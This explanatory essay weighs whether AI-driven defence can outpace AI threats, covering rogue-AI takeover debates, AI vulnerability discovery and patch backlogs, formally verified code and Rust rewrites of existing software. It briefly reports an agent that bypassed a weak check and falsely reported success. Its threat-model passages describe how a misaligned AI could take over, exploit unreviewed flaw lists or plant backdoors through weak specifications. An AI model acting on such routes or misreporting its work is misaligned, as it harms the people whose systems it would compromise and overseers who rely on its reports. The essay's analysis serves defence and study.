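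Buterin expects people to take defence seriously once their survival depends on it. Yudkowsky replied by raising a much smaller problem that was causing concern by mid-2025, "AI-induced psychosis", in which people become delusional over the course of conversations with a chatbot. If defensive AI reliably stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of these delusions, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.

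The example is weaker than it sounds, because few people foresaw the problem and no company stood to earn much by solving it. People might try harder to protect a water supply. But Yudkowsky's question still undermines the inference from "AI could build this defence" to "someone will have built it in time". Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a case where the stakes were large and obvious. Security experts at major AI companies told Kokotajlo that the Chinese state had probably already penetrated their systems, yet the companies avoided measures that might work, because these would slow them down against competitors.

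Law also restrains defenders more than attackers. Barten and Martin point out that the owners of a defensive AI must obey the law or face liability, so their system cannot copy itself onto other people's servers or seize a suspicious machine abroad. A private security company has little authority outside its clients' networks. Police can act only within their own territory and after somebody has broken the law, so they could not stop an AI that gained power entirely legally. Legitimacy does bring defenders benefits such as lawful income, public trust and help from the authorities, and Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

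Ordinary security improves through failure, because a company that suffers a breach fixes the cause and others learn from it. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working at the level of capability where a failure kills everyone. People can practise on weaker systems, but not on a fully dangerous one. But Barten and Martin think a weaker misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it might attack early, gambling on a small chance of success, which would give defenders a warning and some practice. Soares calls it wishful thinking to hope that a warning would make people take the danger seriously, citing the American response to Covid-19.

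### Whether the AI would win

The commenter titotal objected that Soares treats victory by an early rogue AI as near certain without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. In Go, only a year separated the first time an AI beat a professional from the last time a professional beat the best AI. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play millions of practice games without consequence, while a failed takeover attempt might end with the AI switched off. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it dicey to try to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence. Lawfare's review of the book considered it still an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

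In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives defenders more chances to stop it, since AIs that win through numbers need computers, money and equipment, and somebody could block their access to each.

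Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a much faster possibility seriously. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) opens with a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using little computing power. The main objection to such a quick takeover is that chips, robots and power stations depend on human industry, so an AI that wrecked civilisation early would soon lose its electricity. Byrnes answers that an AI could keep industry running while it gained control of the people who run it, and he points out that Stalin became a dictator without superhuman abilities. A critic replied that Stalin needed years of patience and an important office to start from, which is also how the AI in AI 2027 succeeds. Byrnes also thinks that even after a collapse, a few solar-powered machines could salvage parts and rebuild slowly, with no deadline.

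Even if the objection about logistics is right and defenders have time to notice and respond, they are not protected against weapons that already exist. An AI that could cause a nuclear war would not need to build anything first. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin, considered nuclear weapons the biggest risk and recommended Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for its discussion of them. He thought defences like Buterin's might work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far beyond human ability. He called them a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years, but still considered them potentially crucial.

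Kokotajlo also wants more defensive technology, but he would not rely on it. He believes offence generally beats defence with AI. He favours international coordination to govern AGI development, and thinks it is reasonably likely to work even so. He compared such coordination to the UN Security Council, and Noah Weinberger, a political science student, pointed out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and that two of them are the main competitors in the race to AGI.

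## How fast AI finds and fixes software flaws

Buterin's hope for software depends on AI removing flaws faster than programmers add them. AI tools now find flaws very quickly, so the dispute is now over whether anyone can fix them as quickly. If nobody can, the tools mostly produce a long list of known weaknesses, which attackers with similar tools can also compile.

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by the American military's research agency, DARPA, suggested that one system might both find and fix software flaws. Seven automated systems searched open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, for flaws the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The organisers scored the patches with automatic tests, but in an ordinary open-source project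 a maintainer, the person responsible for the code, has to read each patch and decide whether to accept it.

### What became of Anthropic's findings

In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for defensive work, and also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be real and as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of 75 patches.

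The 530 reported flaws included some that Anthropic had not checked, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The count of 75 patched flaws was probably too low, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic accepted that the low number also reflected a real problem. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

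By November the 90 days had passed for everything in the May figures. The table covers flaws of every severity. The May counts of reports and patches come from Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November counts come from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
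| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But new reports outnumbered new patches by more than six to one, so the number of reports without a known patch tripled. That number overstates the remaining work because it includes duplicates, false alarms and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

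VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of them since September. It did not explain why the dashboard's total is 629. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may account for some of the difference. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws. This makes the programme look worse than it is, because outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those suspected flaws and maintainers cannot patch flaws they have not been told about.

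The first delay is in checking whether reported flaws are real. In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, but they also have to check its findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

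The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. They count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or it lies outside the threats a project tries to defend against. Curl is a single project, so its rate may be unusual. But only maintainers can accept a patch, so their standard better indicates how much fixing remains.

### Why firms fixed their own code faster

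According to Anthropic's May update, companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, or about 100 a day. They used a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. The open-source projects patched about three a day between May and November.

Anthropic explained that firms were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordinating with whoever found the flaw. The people who run the scan inside a firm can order, test and release the repair, whereas a volunteer has to check whether a stranger's report is true and may have ten more waiting. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the firms had found or how serious the repaired ones were, so the firms may have fixed the easy ones first while their backlogs grew.

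The Firefox case suggests that staff and tools matter more than whether the code is open. The browser is open source, but Mozilla has its own engineers and a system for testing, removing duplicates and checking patches. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how Mozilla built AI into that system. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed for one release, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

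Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of producing a report from the costs of checking it, proving that it matters, preparing a fix and getting the fix reviewed. As an invented example, suppose a tool writes 1,000 reports at $20 each, and a specialist paid $100 an hour spends an hour on each. Half the reports are real, and each real flaw then needs three hours of patching and testing and two hours of review at the same rate. The total is $370,000, or $740 per accepted fix. Making the reports free would lower that to $700, while using AI to halve the hours people spend would lower it to $390.

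Companies are now funding work to fix software flaws. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell. It had fixed more than 400 new flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for patching open-source software, automating that work and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The Next Web (2026) noted that a person still has to approve every patch.

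### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a team gets 8 reports of flaws a day and can fix 10 a day. In the simplest queueing model, reports and repairs come at random moments and the team works on one flaw at a time. The average backlog is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the repair rate. Here ρ is 0.8, so the backlog averages 4 flaws. Dividing that by the 8 daily reports gives an average of half a day from report to fix.

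| What AI speeds up | Reports a day | Fixes a day | Average backlog | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 10 | 4 | 12 hours |
| Both, twofold | 16 | 20 | 4 | 6 hours |
| Finding only | 16 | 10 | grows by 6 a day | keeps growing |
| Fixing only | 8 | 20 | 0.67 | 2 hours |

Doubling the speed of both finding and fixing flaws halves the time each flaw stays open but leaves the backlog unchanged, because ρ stays the same. Doubling only the speed of finding adds more than 2,000 flaws to the backlog in a year.

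If attackers also become twice as fast, each flaw is open for half as long but faces twice the risk of attack per hour, so the chance that an attacker uses it to break in stays the same. But twice as many flaws pass through the queue each day, so the number of daily break-ins doubles.

How long that lasts depends on whether the extra reports come from an old stock of flaws or from new code. Suppose a body of software contains 10,000 hidden flaws. Programmers add 1,000 a year, and existing tools find 10% of the stock a year, so the stock stays level. If a new tool searches ten times as fast, reports rise sharply at first. In the long run, though, the tool finds only the 1,000 flaws a year that programmers add, and the hidden stock settles at 1,000.

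Someone still has to fix the other 9,000 flaws. If programmers add 1,000 new flaws a year, a team that can repair 1,200 a year reduces the backlog by only 200 and needs 45 years to clear it. A team that can repair 2,400 a year needs about six and a half. If programmers add flaws faster than the team can fix them, the backlog never clears, however good the search is. Buterin's endgame describes the state after the backlog is gone, while his critics mostly worry about the years before that.

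### Three models from 2026

Three mathematical models published in 2026 also include attackers. The size of the AI speed-up is an assumption in each, so the models show what would follow from a given speed-up but cannot predict how large it will be.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the model, attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. Multiplying every rate by four left the backlog unchanged but quadrupled successful exploits. When new flaws and attacks sped up but fixing did not, the average backlog rose from 42% to 81% of the reference level used for scaling, and exploits rose more than sixfold.

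The absolute numbers are less trustworthy. If five flaws arrive per unit of time and at most 2.5 are patched, attackers must eventually exploit at least 2.5, but the paper gives 2.06. An exploitation rate of around half is also far higher than any rate in real data.

The paper's evidence on repairs is stronger, drawing on 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024, some of which stayed open far longer than the average suggests. In a simulation based on this data, a defender who shifted effort as the backlog changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same budget. A real organisation may not be able to reassign its engineers so freely.

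*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a crowd of attackers that gathers around each flaw until someone patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is below both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity. In its example, the crowd grows at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, so each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. After AI doubles the abilities of both sides, the crowd grows at 0.55 and discovery runs at only 0.50, so the average becomes infinite. A few flaws that stay open for a very long time push the average up without limit, even though not every flaw attracts endless attacks.

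The result depends on doubling the rate at which the crowd attracts attackers without changing the rate at which they finish and leave. The crowd's growth is the difference between these two rates, so it more than tripled. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34, because the example holds the rate of new flaws fixed. In a second version, where attackers lose interest over time, the average never becomes infinite. More generally, the slower of the two defences sets the limit, so faster patching does not help with flaws that defenders have not found.

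Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated a network of 260 connected systems using invented data. Intruders could spread more easily to systems with unfixed flaws. With AI finding flaws eight times as fast, doubling the capacity to fix them brought the risk score to 0.657. Segmentation, which divides a network to make it harder for intruders to move through, brought it to 0.828, and doing both brought it to 0.623. The abstract stresses that segmentation can work better than faster fixing in networks built around a few hubs, but faster fixing reduced risk more in this comparison.

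### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws software contains long before AI could search for them. The number matters because fixing one flaw removes a meaningful share of an attacker's options only if the program has few, whereas an attacker facing a program with thousands can use another.

Eric Rescorla's 2005 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found little evidence that finding flaws made the remaining ones scarcer. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or wine* reached a more hopeful result. It covered seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security. Most of the reported flaws had been there since the first version studied, and reports of those old flaws became less frequent. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, estimated that they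 lasted nearly seven years on average. Outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of a given stockpile in a typical year, which suggests that many flaws exist or that few people were looking.

In 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview later found 271. So a falling rate of discovery may only mean that people have found most of what their current tools can detect.

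Anthropic's count of suspected flaws grew by about 29 a day between May and early September, then by about 215 a day until November. Newer models and more projects contributed to the acceleration, so it does not show that any one program has an endless supply of flaws.

Duplicate findings may be better evidence. VulnCheck counted two in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. It treats the increase as a failure, because findings had waited so long that other people got to them first. But a shrinking pool of undiscovered flaws would also produce more duplicates. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch. Similarly, if one tool finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the program probably contains about 200. If only two are the same, the estimate is 4,000. This estimate is too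 low when both tools are good at finding the same kinds of flaw, which similar AI models probably are.

The number of published flaws is also growing quickly. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new ones in 2026 by early November. Its figures imply an average of about 5,900 a month in the first half of the year and roughly 13,000 a month since July. The increase could mean that AI is clearing out old flaws, that people are writing more flawed code, or simply that they are reporting more of what they find.

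### Attackers use few of the flaws

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI tools, or 1.3%. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), the report's author, Patrick Garrity, thinks that for now AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

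The share of published flaws with known attacks fell in large part because more flaws were published. The number of published flaws rose 45% on the previous six months, while the number with known attacks still rose 10%, The Next Web reported. The median time from publication to a known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so many flaws published in the spring had had little time to attract attackers by the end of June. For almost a quarter of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication, too early to be prevented by patching that starts with the public notice.

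These figures cover only the criminals and spies whom somebody has caught, so they don't show how many flaws an AI would use if it could build exploits with almost no effort. Defenders could protect themselves with far fewer repairs if they knew in advance which 1% of flaws attackers would exploit. But the low share suggests that attackers already have more flaws available than they need, so fixing a random half of them might barely slow attackers down.

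### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic's policy is to give defenders its strongest models first. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations, some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

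The head start will be short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Maintainers issued about three patches a day from May to November. Even if no more reports arrived, at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the ones without a known patch, or nearly two years if half of those needed no patch.

Glasswing's partners may be moving faster with their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized this lack of detail, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

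Restricting access to Mythos Preview keeps it away from criminals, but does not help if the AI doing the hardening is misaligned. A misaligned model that could read its developer's records would find tens of thousands of suspected flaws that no human has reviewed and a list of maintainers who have not yet responded.

### What a falling stock would look like

The number of flaws AI finds does not show whether the remaining stock is shrinking, because that number rises whether the supply is limited or endless. A better test is to search the same code repeatedly. Mozilla could keep an old version of Firefox, fix every flaw AI finds in it, and have each new model search it again. If stronger models found fewer and fewer flaws, the stock would be shrinking. If each one found hundreds more, as Mythos Preview did after Opus 4.6, the earlier searches would have found only a small share of the flaws.

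If AI is clearing out the old flaws in software that keeps changing, newly found flaws should increasingly come from recent code. More overlap between the flaws found by different companies' tools would also suggest that the old ones are being cleared out.

Exploit prices would provide a check that does not rely on developers' own reports. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and note that prices had risen as manufacturers hardened their products. If working exploits became more expensive while AI made finding them cheaper, attackers would probably be running short of usable flaws. Prices for phone exploits are weak evidence about hospital servers, though, so showing a wider shortage would also require a fall in the number of flaws that attackers use across ordinary software. That number was still rising in the first half of 2026.

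## Whether AI can write and prove code without exploitable flaws

Fixing flaws faster cannot clear the backlog while programmers keep adding new ones, so much of the hope for hardening depends on code that is correct before anyone runs it. AI could help by writing a mathematical proof alongside each new program. It could also rewrite old programs in a language whose compiler rejects common mistakes, which takes less work but guarantees less.

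Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said in October 2026 that every piece of software he had seen that was "not formally verified is found to have a tremendous number of vulnerabilities", MeriTalk reported. This is a reason to want proofs, but it is one official's impression. Verified programs are also few and small, so they would have fewer flaws even without proofs.

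### A proof about one small function

Suppose a bank wants a function that takes money out of an account and never leaves a negative balance. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, the whole job takes a few lines:

```
def withdraw (balance amount : Int) : Int :=
  if amount ≤ balance then balance - amount else balance

theorem never_negative (balance amount : Int) (h : 0 ≤ balance) :
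    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount := by
  unfold withdraw
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program, which subtracts the amount if the account holds enough and otherwise leaves the balance alone. The next two are the specification, which requires that for all whole numbers, a balance that starts at zero or more ends at zero or more. The last two are the proof, which has Lean take the program's two branches separately and do the arithmetic in each. If the amount is no larger than the balance, subtracting it leaves at least zero, and otherwise the balance hasn't changed. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts the theorem only if the proof is valid. The proof covers every pair of numbers, whereas a tester could try a million pairs and still miss a bad one.

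The function still has a flaw. A customer who withdraws −50 from an account holding 100 ends up with 150, and the proof holds because 150 isn't negative. If the bank also required that a withdrawal never raise the balance, the proof would fail and expose the mistake. But a useless function that always returns 0 would meet both requirements. To rule that out, the specification has to give the exact result for every input, which makes it look much like the program.

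### From twenty person-years to four weeks

Verified software stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, with about 8,700 lines of C, did what a detailed specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel.

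*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Most tasks needed only a single function. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof search to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author must supply more of the steps. Models also did best in Dafny on *AlgoVeri* (2026), which used matching problems in all three languages.

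Whole projects are harder, because a change to one file can break proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) is a test built from 43 real software projects with 2,705 specifications. The best agent finished 27 projects, and ten were not finished by any agent. The agents often tried to prove each specification separately instead of building the shared library of intermediate results they needed.

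Better tools and expert guidance make a big difference. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reported that standard coding agents met only two of seven specifications for storage systems that spread data over several machines. A dedicated system met all seven, at an average of $106 and 6.8 hours each. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel not written with proof in mind, and found 11 bugs in the process. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

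*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a JIT compiler. AI agents wrote all of it, including a proof that the finished program never crashes on any input. Attackers favour this kind of program. A JIT compiler turns a web page's code into machine instructions while the page runs, so attackers can supply its input. Every Chrome exploit caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the part of the browser that displays pages, and 60% of those came from bugs in the JavaScript engine.

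| | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | about 200,000 | 23 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | about 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days, two authors |
| SafeJIT (2026) | 6,476 | about 485,000 | 75 | four weeks, one researcher |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Klein's team proved that seL4 follows a full description of its behaviour, while Ebner proved only that SafeJIT doesn't crash. But both 2026 proofs cover the compiled program, so unlike the 2009 proof, they don't assume that the C compiler is correct. Ebner has not yet released his proofs, so outsiders cannot check the result, and an AI agent wrote the paper at his direction. Even so, proving a few thousand lines of code seems to take far less human effort than it used to.

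### What a proof leaves out

SafeJIT's theorem does not guarantee that the engine computes the right answers. A program could even write to the wrong object without violating the theorem, provided the memory was writable. Ebner's proof rules out much of this internally, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The xv6 proof does not show that one program cannot observe another's data, which matters a great deal if a misaligned AI is looking for passwords. Researchers did extend seL4's proofs to cover confidentiality, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes.

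Buterin believes that human intentions are hard to specify but the security of a critical system is not. The 2026 proofs partly support this view, since Ebner states "never crashes" in a few lines. But an intruder with a stolen password logs in as the specification allows, and Gazlay said attackers of critical infrastructure are "still just walking in" with familiar tools.

A proof also holds only for the model of the machine that it assumes. SafeJIT's first model left out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps recently used instructions. On a real chip, the engine could have run stale code because it ignored failed requests to clear the cache. The model also assumed that Linux would never allocate very high memory addresses, but on some systems it can. Both bugs survived until Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to review the assumptions, which took minutes. Some omissions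 are harder to repair. The Spectre attacks of 2018 read secrets from tiny differences in processor timing, and a proof based on a model without timing cannot rule out such attacks.

The checking tools can have bugs too. The software that translated the processor model into Lean made every floating-point register eight bits wide because it dropped a pair of brackets. Proof checkers are small so that experts can inspect them, but *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. That checker, now named Rocq, is the one used for xv6.

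### Code from an author nobody trusts

These gaps matter more if the AI writing the code is misaligned. Proofs have an advantage here because people don't have to trust the code's author. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a senior engineer who reads a 25-line specification and leaves the checker to verify 5,000 lines of generated code. An AI trying to plant a back door would need a specification that didn't rule it out, a flaw in the checker or a gap in the model of the machine.

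The 25 lines still need careful reading. Ye's team let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, like the bank function that always returns 0. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One agent bypassed a weak check and reported success, and another piece of code passed every proof even though two inputs to a key calculation were swapped. A person should therefore write or at least approve the specification, and the agent should not be able to edit it or add unproved assumptions.

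Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro built a much larger plan on this idea in their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems*, which calls proof the only path to controllable AGI. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a short and simple program can check it. People could therefore let a powerful AI write software and run only the software that comes with a valid proof, since even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They also want hardware that will not run anything without such a proof.

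Andrew Dickson replied in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols and hold in the world only as far as the symbols describe it. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, he thought nobody could model the bodies and societies involved in enough detail or measure their starting state. He also doubted that AI would improve such models in time.

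SafeJIT's two bugs are small examples of Dickson's problem, and they arose in a processor that has an official mathematical description. But engineers could correct the description and prove the program again, because manufacturers build chips to follow a description, while the immune system was not built to follow one. So Dickson's objection is weak against verified kernels but strong against the hope of proving that an AI will do no harm in the world at large.

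ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, is working between those extremes. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's proposed actions in a particular setting, such as balancing a power grid, against a mathematical model of that setting and a safety specification. The gatekeeper would have to prove that the risk stays below an agreed limit. Grids are easier to model than people, so a working gatekeeper for a grid would only partly answer Dickson.

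### Rewriting old code

Most existing software will not get a proof soon. The cheaper option is to translate it into the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. *The Great Refactor* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, proposes translating 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 for about $100 million. It estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

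In May 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, to Rust from 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes running up to 64 copies of Claude at once, with some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it. After 11 days the new version passed Bun's whole test suite. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made Claude, but his claim that the new version is in real use has some outside support. Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

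Rust's guarantees can make a bug less dangerous without removing it. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error that could write past the end of a list, and the Rust port copied it. The Rust version crashed when this happened, which is less serious than silently corrupting memory, since that can let an attacker in.

Rust does not catch faulty logic. Bun's port to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step was placed inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler lifts some of its checks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. One of them is a JavaScript engine with its own JIT compiler, which Rust's guarantees would not be enough to secure because it generates machine code at run time.

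Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line. At that rate, the Great Refactor's 100 million lines would cost $31 million in computing. Staff and review would cost extra. Bun was also unusually easy to port, because its test suite makes more than a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in. Since no deterministic tool can translate every C program into safe Rust, as Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* points out, tests have to catch most of the translator's mistakes. IFP wants to start with neglected libraries that have good tests, but neglected libraries often lack them.

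*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise systems of many millions of lines in months. The essay responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner worked faster than that, though on a program he had created himself. Proof is still far slower than translation. At SafeJIT's pace, one researcher would need 40 million lines of proof and more than six years to prove a program of Bun's size. More agents working in parallel could shorten the time, but the proof might also grow faster than the program, as SafeJIT's did when Ebner added features.

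### Attacking a rebuilt system

Bun would make a good test. The last Zig version and the first Rust version do the same job, so outsiders could give the best models the same budget to attack each one and count the working exploits. Sumner's team has put the port through 11 rounds of security review, but his account omits how many flaws they found. The reviewer and the model that wrote the code were both Anthropic products, and a model from another company might find different things, as happened with SafeJIT.

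For verified software, how an attack succeeds matters as much as how many succeed. An exploit that broke the proved property on a machine matching the model would mean the checker or the proof was faulty, which would damage the whole approach. An exploit through timing or an odd processor feature would support Dickson, and an attack with a stolen password would show that the attacker did not need a flaw in the code. A year of well-funded attacks by the strongest models that failed against seL4 but succeeded against unverified kernels of similar size would be much better evidence than Gazlay's impression. The attackers should then try again after a year of ordinary updates, since every change to the code can invalidate part of the proof.

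## How long fixes take to reach running software

A repaired or verified program protects a machine only once somebody installs it. AI may find the flaw and write the patch, but the machine's owner decides when to update, and some machines no longer have an attentive owner. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, showed how much installing updates matters.

### From a suspicion to a patch

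PHP's maintainers had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024. That year the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code, but the budget covered only the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing what the auditors had found, a contract developer for the foundation, the non-profit that funds work on PHP, noticed a problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. PHP drops whatever it is doing, which can leave a half-built piece of data, and the cleanup code then treats that data as complete.

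Nobody knew how an attacker could use the PHP flaw, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or forcing add-on makers to change their code. The security team wanted consensus but could not settle on a repair, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites*.

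On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit that OpenAI paid for, and twelve days later it reported a way to take over a server without a password. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, though a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said that a human had decided where to look. OpenAI traced the same cause on the day of Calif's report, and Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August. Since three friendly teams made these discoveries within two weeks of one another, an attacker with a similar model might have done so too, so each further week of secrecy was a risk.

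PHP's maintainers made the repair their top priority and still needed 71 days to release it. The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* quotes the director as saying that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and that the project receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago. AI tools helped check reports and reproduce attacks, but people judged each report and chose the repair. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the foundation now plans to let the security team decide by majority and to bring in its leadership earlier. Better AI would not have brought about either of these changes in procedure.

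### The leak

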